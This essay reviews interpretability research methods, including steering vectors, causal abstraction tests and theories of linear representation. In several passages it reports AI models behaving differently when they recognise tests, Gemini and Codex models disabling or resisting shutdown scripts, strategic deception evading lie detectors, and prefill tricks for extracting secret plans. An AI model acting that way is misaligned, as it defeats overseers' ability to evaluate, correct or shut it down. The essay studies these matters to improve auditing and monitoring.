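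The leading example for this argument comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nobody had used a theory of learning to predict that the model would represent "this is a test" as a direction, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the simple vector, despite the work that had gone into them.

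### What a successful intervention shows

Suppose a network takes two numbers and outputs the difference of their squares. It might square both and subtract, or it might multiply their sum by their difference. Because $x^2 - y^2 = (x+y)(x-y)$, the two methods agree on every input, and no test of the outputs can tell them apart. An interchange intervention can, by running the network on (5, 3) but replacing its first intermediate value with the one from a run on (7, 3). The output is then $49 - 9 = 40$ if the network subtracts squares, and $10 \times 2 = 20$ if it multiplies the sum by the difference.

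| Hypothesis | First value, before and after the swap | Second value | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, then subtracts | 25 → 49 | 9 | 40 |
| Multiplies sum by difference | 8 → 10 | 2 | 20 |

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations over a given range of inputs. Both hypotheses in the table are behaviourally faithful, but at most one matches the steps the network takes.

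Philosophers of science have long discussed explanations of this type. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation is valuable partly because it shows how to change the outcome. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues add that internal structure explains something only once researchers have confirmed its role by observing how it affects the whole system's output.

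In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compare their work to biology, since a simple training procedure produces complicated mechanisms much as evolution's simple principles produce intricate organisms. In one experiment, they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and suspected that it first worked out "Texas" and then looked up the capital. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the comparison with biology is apt, a theory of training might explain as little about such a mechanism as the theory of natural selection explains about the anatomy of the liver, and researchers would still have to study the mechanism directly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts thinks that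 networks should be much easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

An intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason, which is a problem for the first premise. The vector in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment might have encoded something related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests. Subtracting it would then have caused bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it happened. They also report that several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone. Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because when an experimenter removes one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair.

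The usual reply is to look for a case where the rival explanations predict different results. In a model known to act the same way whether or not it is being tested, the vector should still increase misbehaviour if it adds misbehaviour directly, but should have no effect if it works by removing awareness of tests. The premise is sound if it means that a successful intervention supports a claim over rivals that predicted a different result. It also requires some limit on how researchers translate activations into the variables of their hypothesis, because with complete freedom they can make almost any hypothesis pass.

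### Predicting new cases

Explanations can fit by luck, especially when researchers have many to choose from. Suppose they want a direction that tracks deception and have ten labelled transcripts. A direction unrelated to deception, with an even chance of getting each label right, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. In a dictionary of 10,000 such directions, about ten will match all the labels by chance. Testing those ten on another ten transcripts would probably eliminate them all.

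*High-level approaches to rigor in interpretability* reports a sceptic's impression that much of the early work in the field amounted to "just-so stories", though the sceptic has since noticed an improvement. The standard protection against such stories is to make predictions about new cases, and these predictions need not involve a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems on a computer. Its instructions included a warning that a shutdown would come before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. From the model's written reasoning, the team guessed that two conflicting demands had confused it and that it had no wish to survive. If they were right, the resistance would end when the prompt gave shutdown absolute priority over the maths. With that change, the model always complied.

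Testing an explanation on new cases guards against luck only within the range those cases cover. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which are specialised for programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so a prediction that was correct for one model failed for others. A whole set of test cases can also share a flaw. In another example from the DeepMind team, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. Holding back a random half of the benchmark would not expose the problem, because both halves would contain the same sort of lie.

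Defenders of testing can reply that researchers should choose new cases that differ from the old ones in whatever ways might matter. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly asking how someone could succeed at a proxy task without achieving the real goal, and what would happen on a different distribution of inputs. This is good practice, but it depends on someone thinking of the relevant difference.

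### Genetics before DNA

Alfred Sturtevant published the first genetic map in 1913, 40 years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Nobody yet knew what genes were made of, but breeders knew that fruit flies inherit some traits together more often than others. Sturtevant assumed that genes lie in a line along a chromosome, and that the further apart two genes are, the more often they separate in inheritance.

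Sturtevant found that the genes for yellow bodies and white eyes separated in 1.0% of cases, and those for white eyes and vermilion eyes in 29.7%. If distances add up along the line, yellow and vermilion should separate in 30.7% of cases, and he counted 32.2%. The rule failed over longer distances. Adding a third interval, from vermilion eyes to a gene for stunted wings, gave a predicted separation of 57.6% for yellow bodies and stunted wings, but he counted only 37.6%. He suggested that chromosomes sometimes exchange material twice between distant genes, and that the second exchange puts the two traits back together.

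This was the kind of regularity described in the third premise. It predicted the results of crosses nobody had yet made, and geneticists could see where it stopped working by counting flies. They could also intervene, after Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations. Morgan said in his 1934 Nobel lecture that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference at the level of their experiments.

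Genetics of this sort could not show that something was absent. A gene showed up in a breeding experiment only if it came in at least two versions with visibly different effects. If every fly in the laboratory had the same version, or if the difference mattered only at a temperature nobody had tried, the gene did not appear on the map. A geneticist in 1930 who could work out that two genes lay three units apart still could not establish that a stock of flies carried no harmful genes. Learning the structure of DNA eventually let biologists read the whole sequence, but this did not directly settle such questions, because they still had to find out what each part did.

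A critic can object that people remember the regularities that held up and forget those that failed. Potts instead argues that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares those who disagree to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. He thinks deep causal theories always lead to new hypotheses and techniques. The history of genetics supports him, since much of modern biology depends on knowing what DNA is. This shows how much a theory can add, but the third premise claims only that earlier findings could be reliable without one. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* holds that truly reliable safety applications may require a much better mathematical framework for deep learning, but that careful mathematics is slow compared with changes in engineering practice. Someone could therefore agree that a theory is needed but doubt that it will arrive in time to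 be useful.

### False descriptions that work

Early geneticists pictured genes as indivisible beads on a string. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer used viruses that infect bacteria to show that genetic material can also be exchanged within a gene. The existing gene maps remained useful because the error was far too small to matter for the distances on them.

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. But they did not know how to interpret an error that was lower but still not zero, or how low it had to be. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. On a task, researchers can measure error against a requirement. If a monitor has to catch 90% of the lies in a set of conversations, they can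 count how many it catches. Nanda and colleagues therefore want even ambitious reverse-engineering to be judged by results on tasks instead of by reconstruction error.

One objection is that an error can be harmless for one purpose but fatal for another. For example, the little that an SAE misses may contain everything that matters for deception. The premise allows for this by requiring researchers to measure the error where they use the approximation. But researchers cannot measure the error for a claim about situations that nobody has tried.

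Philosophers disagree about whether a network has one true description that inaccurate ones approximate. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network must have one correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and on their view researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose. This view undermines the demand that an auditor first show that a decomposition is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers' explanations match it to a greater or lesser degree. The disagreement has little effect on safety claims that something is absent from a model, such as a hidden objective, because on either view researchers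 need a decomposition that would have revealed it.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes this practical approach furthest. It proposes training an AI assistant to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts, then predict the model's behaviour from that list. The list is sparse so that people can inspect it. The method does not depend on the model itself working with a few sparse features, and the linear representation hypothesis could be false without invalidating it.

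Theories of learning are approximations too, so they depend on the fourth premise. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, compares the assumptions of singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, the idealised spring that physicists use to model many real systems. He thinks finite-size effects limit how well the theory applies to real networks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a theorem about networks whose features barely change during training may explain why they converge but not how they learn features.

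### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

*Ambitious* researchers want a complete account of how a network works. *Pragmatic* researchers want tools that do better than simpler ones on a stated task, and accept partial understanding if it is enough for the task. Nanda and colleagues recommend first trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more elaborate methods only when these fail. They doubt that near-complete reverse-engineering is within reach. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

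Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in a personal capacity a few days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once that a programmer would otherwise find one by one. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

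That reason closely resembles the case for a theory of learning, but Gao measures progress by experiment. One of his tests replaces a feature's real activations with those a written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs well. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to move to stricter ones. Gao points to progress since 2022, when a well-known account of one simple behaviour in a language model involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models that they had trained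 to be easier to interpret, so part of the gain comes from changing the models.

One commenter objected that full understanding is impossible even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it.

How much of a network researchers should try to explain is a separate question from what would justify their explanations. Gao is ambitious and relies on causal tests, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are ambitious but want statistical foundations. Greenspan and colleagues want theory but don't seek a complete account, since they hope to bound what the unexplained part of a network can do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) even includes Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob, both advocates of theory, among the people it associates with pragmatic interpretability.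 Nanda and colleagues are pragmatic and rely on tests, but say they would be delighted if singular learning theory produced a method that verifiably worked.

Many of the replies to DeepMind's post addressed a third question, how to choose research projects. One commenter argued that asking in advance how a project will have an impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should do curiosity-driven work, but want it to end in a test that could show the insight is wrong.

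### When a result carries over to a new setting

Galileo's telescope also raises the question that defenders of testing most need to answer, which is why success in cases we can check should count as evidence about cases we can't. In Bau's account, Galileo showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, so the senators could check the telescope by waiting. Nobody could check the moons of Jupiter that way, and a contemporary critic, Martin Horky, accepted that the telescope worked on Earth but insisted that it gave false images of the heavens. It was reasonable to ask why success with ships should count as evidence about planets.

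A workable rule would be that a result from one setting supports a claim about another if researchers can say how the two settings differ and, for each difference that might matter, have either varied it and seen the result hold or have an independent reason to think it makes no difference. Other astronomers, using other telescopes, saw the same moons. There was also reason to expect lenses to bend light from a planet the same way they bend light from a ship. In interpretability, the independent reason could be a theory of learning, a proof about the finished model, or a record of similar cases.

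Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, and arithmetic is enough to predict a monitor's overall catch rate. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of deceptive answers in ordinary conversations and 40% in programming tasks. If programming accounts for 10% of the deceptive answers, the monitor catches 89.5% overall. If that share rises to 50%, it catches 67.5%. No new test is necessary as long as the rates within each group stay the same. If people start using the model for something in neither group, the old figures don't give a rate for it.

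Carrying a result over to a new model is harder. Nanda and colleagues think that a finding about a present-day model is mostly useful as evidence that the method behind it works. By the rule above, evidence for a method requires testing it on many models, and a thousand prompts to one model count as one case. Researchers can also take a change they expect in future models and make it in a current one. For example, one way to extract a secret from a model is to write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter on the DeepMind post predicted that this will work less well as models get better at recognising the trick, and suggested teaching a current model about it to see whether the method still works.

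The rule is hardest to satisfy for the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody may have thought to vary the difference that matters. An auditor who relies on tests alone can still make a more limited claim, based on how often the same method has found planted objectives in similar models.

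## Why causal tests depend on an assumption about encoding

An experimenter who wants to swap the part of an activation that encodes a country first has to decide which part that is. Activations aren't labeled, so every test of this kind relies on some way of translating them into the variables of a hypothesis. That translation has to be limited in some way, so defenders of causal testing need an assumption about how networks encode information, even if they don't need a theory that explains it.

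### From a hypothesis to a score

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. An algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, and that machine learning researchers call the hierarchical equality task. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

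Testing a hypothesis about how a network does the task takes four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm with intermediate variables. Here $M_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $M_2$ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if $M_1 = M_2$.
2. Choose an *alignment map* $\phi$, the function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. It rewrites an activation $h$ as an equally long list of numbers, and assigns some of them to each variable: $\phi(h) = (m_1, m_2, r)$, where $r$ is whatever is left over. The map must be invertible, so that the experimenter can translate back.
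3. Perform an interchange intervention, taking $m_1$ from a source input and everything else from a base input, and translate the result back into an activation:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m_1^{\text{source}},\ m_2^{\text{base}},\ r^{\text{base}}\big).$$

4. Compare the network's output with the output of the algorithm after the same swap.

Suppose the base input is a diamond and a square, followed by two smiling faces. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is no. In the source input, the first pair matches, so putting the source's value of $M_1$ into the base run should change the answer to yes. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

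Researchers seldom know the alignment map $\phi$ in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the swaps produce the predicted outputs, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out swaps. In the original method, $\phi$ could only rotate the activation space, so each variable had to occupy a flat subspace. This restriction builds the linear representation hypothesis into the test, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it.

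### Four points and a relabelling

A very small network shows what can go wrong without the restriction. Its input is two numbers, each either 1 or −1. The hidden layer copies them, so its activation is identical to the input. The rest of the network multiplies the two numbers and outputs "same" if the product is positive and "different" if it is negative.

The hidden layer has only copied its input, so the hypothesis that it has already worked out whether the signs agree, and stores the result in a variable $S$, is false. But an alignment map can still give each of the four activations two labels, one for $S$ and one for the sign of the first number.

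| Activation | Label for $S$ | Other label | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | same | + | same |
| (1, −1) | different | + | different |
| (−1, 1) | different | − | different |
| (−1, −1) | same | − | same |

If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, 1), replacing the base's $S$ with the source's gives the labels "different" and "+", which belong to the activation (1, −1). The network then answers "different", as the hypothesis predicts. Every combination of labels belongs to exactly one activation, and the network's answer there always agrees with $S$, so the test succeeds for all 16 choices of base and source. The accuracy is 100%, but the comparison of signs happens in the alignment map.

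No rotation could have done this. Suppose $S$ is the coordinate along a direction at angle $\theta$. Swapping that coordinate from (1, −1) into (1, 1) produces the activation $(1 - \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 2\theta)$, and swapping it from (−1, 1) into (1, 1) produces $(-\cos 2\theta,\ 1 - \sin 2\theta)$. The network should answer "different" both times, but that requires $\cos 2\theta$ to be negative in the first case and positive in the second.

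If any map is allowed, the trick also works for variables that don't divide the inputs so neatly. Suppose the proposed algorithm first records whether both numbers are positive. If not, it checks whether both are negative. It answers "same" if either check succeeds. Setting the first variable to "both positive" during a run on (1, −1) should change the answer to "same", but no input has that combination of labels. The map can assign the combination to an activation that no input produces, such as (2, 3), where the network answers "same". A space of real numbers always has unused points like this.

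Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version. If alignment maps may be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under five conditions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of text and of digital images.
- Distinct inputs have distinct activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
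- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, satisfy the condition about distinct activations with probability 1 when their weights are random (ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer). They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The condition on answers can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

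The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The proof constructs the map using complete information about the network and its activations, and Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

### Maps learned on random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity to test whether the problem arises in practice. The simplest maps assigned individual neurons to variables, others were rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks with several layers.

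A three-layer network, with 16 neurons per layer, performed the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. When the maps were rotations, accuracy for the algorithm with $M_1$ and $M_2$ was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones. With the complex maps, it was close to perfect at every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the assumption that they were encoded linearly. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the network computes the two comparisons early and no longer represents them at the third layer.

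The same algorithm also fitted randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on these networks, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps gradually became more accurate as the networks trained.

The other main task was to identify an indirect object. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex map at the middle layer, the alignment was 100% accurate for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never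 learned the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm after training, though less accurately.

The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map was less accurate around step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

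These random networks preserve plenty of information about their input, and a flexible map can learn to do the task with that information and then set an activation that produces the right output. Success with the same kind of map on a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network does the task in the hypothesized way. The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

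Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the equality task whose only intermediate variable was an exact copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. A map trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% on them, so it could memorise a small set but could not fit the full one. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign that the maps are contrived. Learning was difficult for this algorithm, but the complex maps for the other algorithms worked well on held-back swaps.

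### Restricting the map

Researchers can make the test stricter by allowing only simple maps such as rotations, but they then assume that the network encodes the variables linearly. Rotations exclude the false hypothesis about $S$ in the four-point example, and in Pythia they separate trained models from untrained ones much better than complex maps do. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between restricted and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear test can miss variables that are encoded non-linearly, as happens in some networks, while an unrestricted test can find variables that the network doesn't use.

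Researchers could instead compare maps of different complexity and prefer the simplest one that works well. This assumes less, since it allows a nonlinear map if there is enough evidence for it. They would still need to decide how to measure complexity and how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. A rotation counts as simple because it takes few operations on the numbers in an activation, but some other operation might be just as easy for a network to perform. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activation. Proposed solutions included limiting how much a probe could memorise and counting the information needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

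Their results give some support to the linear assumption, since linear maps were more accurate when the model was better at the task. They say they find this intuitively persuasive but cannot justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even a linear map may compute part of the answer itself.

Linearity does not rule out every misleading result either. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping a linear subspace changes the output by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input. The network gets its answer from a separate route, which gives a score of 1 or −1, and later layers add $3b$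 to that score.

An experimenter takes a base activation of (−1, 0) and a source activation of (1, 0), and swaps the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The result is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1),$$

so the score changes from −1 to $-1 + 3 = 2$ and the answer flips. It looks as if the diagonal direction encodes the property and the network uses it. But swapping $a$ alone has no effect, because later layers ignore it, and swapping $b$ alone only replaces a 0 with another 0.

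According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may result from particular evaluation methods rather than a fundamental flaw, and that they depend on the definition of causality. In the example, the intervention does change the answer, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network relies on the diagonal direction when nobody intervenes. An experimenter who thought to measure $b$ on ordinary inputs could discover this without a theory of learning, by seeing that $b$ never varies.

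### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues, who offer the fullest defence of causal abstraction against the theorem, point out that philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. The theorem shows that requiring an otherwise unrestricted mapping to respect causes and effects doesn't prevent this, though many philosophers expected it would.

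They respond by separating implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They define implementation relative to a chosen class of permitted maps, and are willing to accept even an unrestricted class. Under any such map, an experimenter can in principle control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and change one variable while leaving the others alone. They think it would be hard to ask for more if the aim were only to understand a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one time. But in practice, people want to know what a system will do in other cases, or after further training.

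Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a circuit that solves the equality task by an odd method. One unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Another computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its output. The two outputs together determine whether the second pair matches, so a relabelling turns this circuit into the two-step algorithm with $M_1$ and $M_2$. To make the circuit behave as though the first pair matched, the experimenter has to fix the unused output and also rewire the answer unit to depend only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues count this as an implementation of the two-step algorithm, but accept that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of how the circuit solves the task.

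A good explanation should help predict new cases. Suppose a child has learned the equality task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction assumes that her own way of processing arrows correctly sets the variable for "the second pair matches". A contrived mapping based on faces gives no reason to expect this.

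Sutter and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models, using sentences with indirect objects. The complex map succeeded on new sentences with names from the training set, but its accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names. Geiger and colleagues also cite research by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict how models would handle variations on a task, such as a price in an unfamiliar currency.

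Requiring a map to generalise assumes less about representation than requiring it to be linear, because a map of any form may pass, but it still involves an assumption. Many maps can agree on all the names in the training set and differ on others. Which of these the search finds depends on the family of maps and on how researchers train them. If the chosen map works for new names, this is evidence that the family suits the network, but it is weaker evidence about inputs that differ in other ways, such as sentences in another language.

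Researchers can also run the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything the network learned. This test would have shown that the perfect scores on Pythia were misleading, and later work on sparse autoencoders needs the same comparison. The test requires no assumption about the form of an encoding, but it can show only that training made a difference, which may not be the difference the hypothesis describes. Training may make matching and non-matching pairs easier for a map to tell apart without making the network use a variable like $M_1$.

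### Several explanations for one network

Ruling out absurd maps may still leave more than one explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of a network. Having several explanations is harmless only if they make the same predictions about the untested cases that matter.

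Joshi and colleagues think researchers should deal with this by stating exactly what they claim to have measured, in three parts. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in a model's refusal rate when a given part of the activation is changed. The *intervention class* is the set of changes that the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. In the four-point network, the estimand would be the proportion of correct answers after swapping $S$ under the chosen map. The equivalence class would include the explanation that the hidden layer merely copies its input, and writing this down would make it clear that the perfect score does not prove that the layer computes $S$.

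They also sort claims by the kind of evidence required, using a "causal ladder" due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- Association: an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable there.
- Intervention: changing the activation changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. This does not show that the activation is the only mechanism, or that the result extends to new kinds of attack.
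- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where an attack succeeded, a specified change would have made the model refuse.

Counterfactual claims are hard to check in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. They are easier to check in a neural network because an experimenter can rerun it on the same prompt with one activation changed. But it is still hard to say which change to the activation counts as changing "honesty" and nothing else, and this again requires an alignment map.

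In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Papers commonly reported an intervention and then said that a component "encodes" something, or that it is "the" circuit for a behaviour. The figure is rough, because most of the papers never stated an estimand and the annotators had to infer the strength of a claim from its verbs, which authors may use out of convention. Agreement between annotators on how confident they were in their ratings was also close to chance. Joshi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the field's terminology is immature, not that its findings are unreliable.

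The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the use. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier still works under any invertible linear mixing of the variables, because a flat boundary that could separate two groups before the mixing has an equivalent after it. Steering requires only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. A monitor for deception could therefore be reliable even if nobody had identified the separate factors behind its score.

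They apply the same reasoning to the pragmatic view that success on well-chosen tasks is enough. Success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations of the network's internals that would succeed on this task but fail on the real goal. Several explanations can remain, as long as they agree about the cases the conclusion covers.

### Whether the assumption needs a derivation

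Causal tests need an assumption about encoding, but researchers can treat it as a hypothesis without first deriving it from a theory of learning. A linear map could have failed on the trained Pythia model or worked equally well on the random one, and neither happened. If it also worked for new names, new tasks and other models, researchers would have good experimental grounds for using linear maps in similar cases. That may be enough to support a claim that a particular variable is present and affects the output.

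Geiger and colleagues define implementation without reference to how a system learned, but they say that explaining its behaviour in new circumstances requires understanding how it works and, specifically, how it learns. This understanding could come from experiments on training or from a mathematical derivation. Either could give a reason to expect a network to encode unfamiliar inputs in the same way as familiar ones.

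The need is greatest for claims that something is absent. If an auditor searches for a variable that represents a hidden objective using only linear maps, the search could miss an objective that the network encodes nonlinearly. An unrestricted search could find one that isn't there, because under the theorem's conditions even an honest network can be mapped to an algorithm that contains a hidden objective, provided that the algorithm gives the same outputs on the inputs considered. A negative result is therefore informative only if the auditor has some reason to think that the permitted maps include the network's own way of encoding such an objective and exclude the contrived ones. Successful interventions on other variables provide some evidence about this, but they cannot show that an undiscovered objective would be encoded the same way. A theory of learning could provide such a reason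 if it covered this kind of variable and its assumptions held for the model under audit.

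## How far existing theory supports linearity and sparsity

Several theories try to explain why networks represent features linearly, or when a method such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover those features. These theories can support a safety claim only if their assumptions hold for the model being audited, usually a large language model.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines two older bodies of theory. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which a trained network represents the variables behind its data up to a linear map. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which those variables can be recovered from an activation with fewer dimensions than there are variables.

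### From hidden variables to a linear map

Suppose a list of hidden variables $z$ determines each image in a dataset, with one entry recording whether there is an elephant, another whether there is a ball, and so on. An unknown process $g$ turns $z$ into an image, and the network $f$ turns the image into an activation. Neither step is linear. Adding the pixels of two photographs, for example, gives a blur and not a photograph of both objects. Patrik Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2024 that the two steps together, $f(g(z))$, can form a linear map. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

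- The hidden variables lie on a sphere, where they form clusters.
- The network learns to classify its inputs, using a linear classifier as its last step, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.
- The activation has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.

A linear map can still mix the variables. If the activation is $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$, a linear probe can recover either variable, but neither neuron corresponds to just one of them. Sparsity makes the variables' directions easier to find. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are rarely nonzero together, most activations lie on two lines, along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are visible in a plot of the activations.

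Predicting the next word is a kind of classification, and language models end with a linear step, so they partly fit the theorem's setting. But the theorem covers only the layer just before that step, while researchers often study earlier layers, and nobody can show that a large model has reached the lowest possible loss. A more serious problem is the assumption that the network has as many dimensions as variables, which rules out the kind of superposition that SAEs are meant to undo. Compressed sensing is needed only when there are fewer dimensions than variables, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also point out that the identifiability results often assume dense variables on a sphere, whereas their own framework needs sparse variables in ordinary flat space.

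They also tested additivity directly by adding a vision model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, then comparing the sum with its activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's activation significantly more than the two separate activations resembled each other. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a sum will resemble anything that resembles either of its parts. Pure addition would also lose the relations between features, so a blue triangle with a red square would have the same activation as a red triangle with a blue square.

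If the theorem did apply to a language model, an auditor could use linear probes to look for any variable behind the training data without worrying that the model had encoded it nonlinearly. One such variable might be whether the speaker in a passage is lying, since people lie in the text that models learn from. But a hidden objective is a property of the model, not of the data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would be represented linearly.

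### How many active features can be recovered

The second link in the argument concerns superposition. If at most $K$ of the $N$ features are active, and the directions are well spread out (random ones will do), a solver can recover the right strengths with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times the expression that Garg and colleagues gave for unrestricted decoding,

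$$K \log(N/K).$$

For 34 million features, this expression comes to about 670 with 50 active and about 5,600 with 500 active. Klindt and colleagues leave out the constant when they plot this condition, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that several thousand activation dimensions could be enough.

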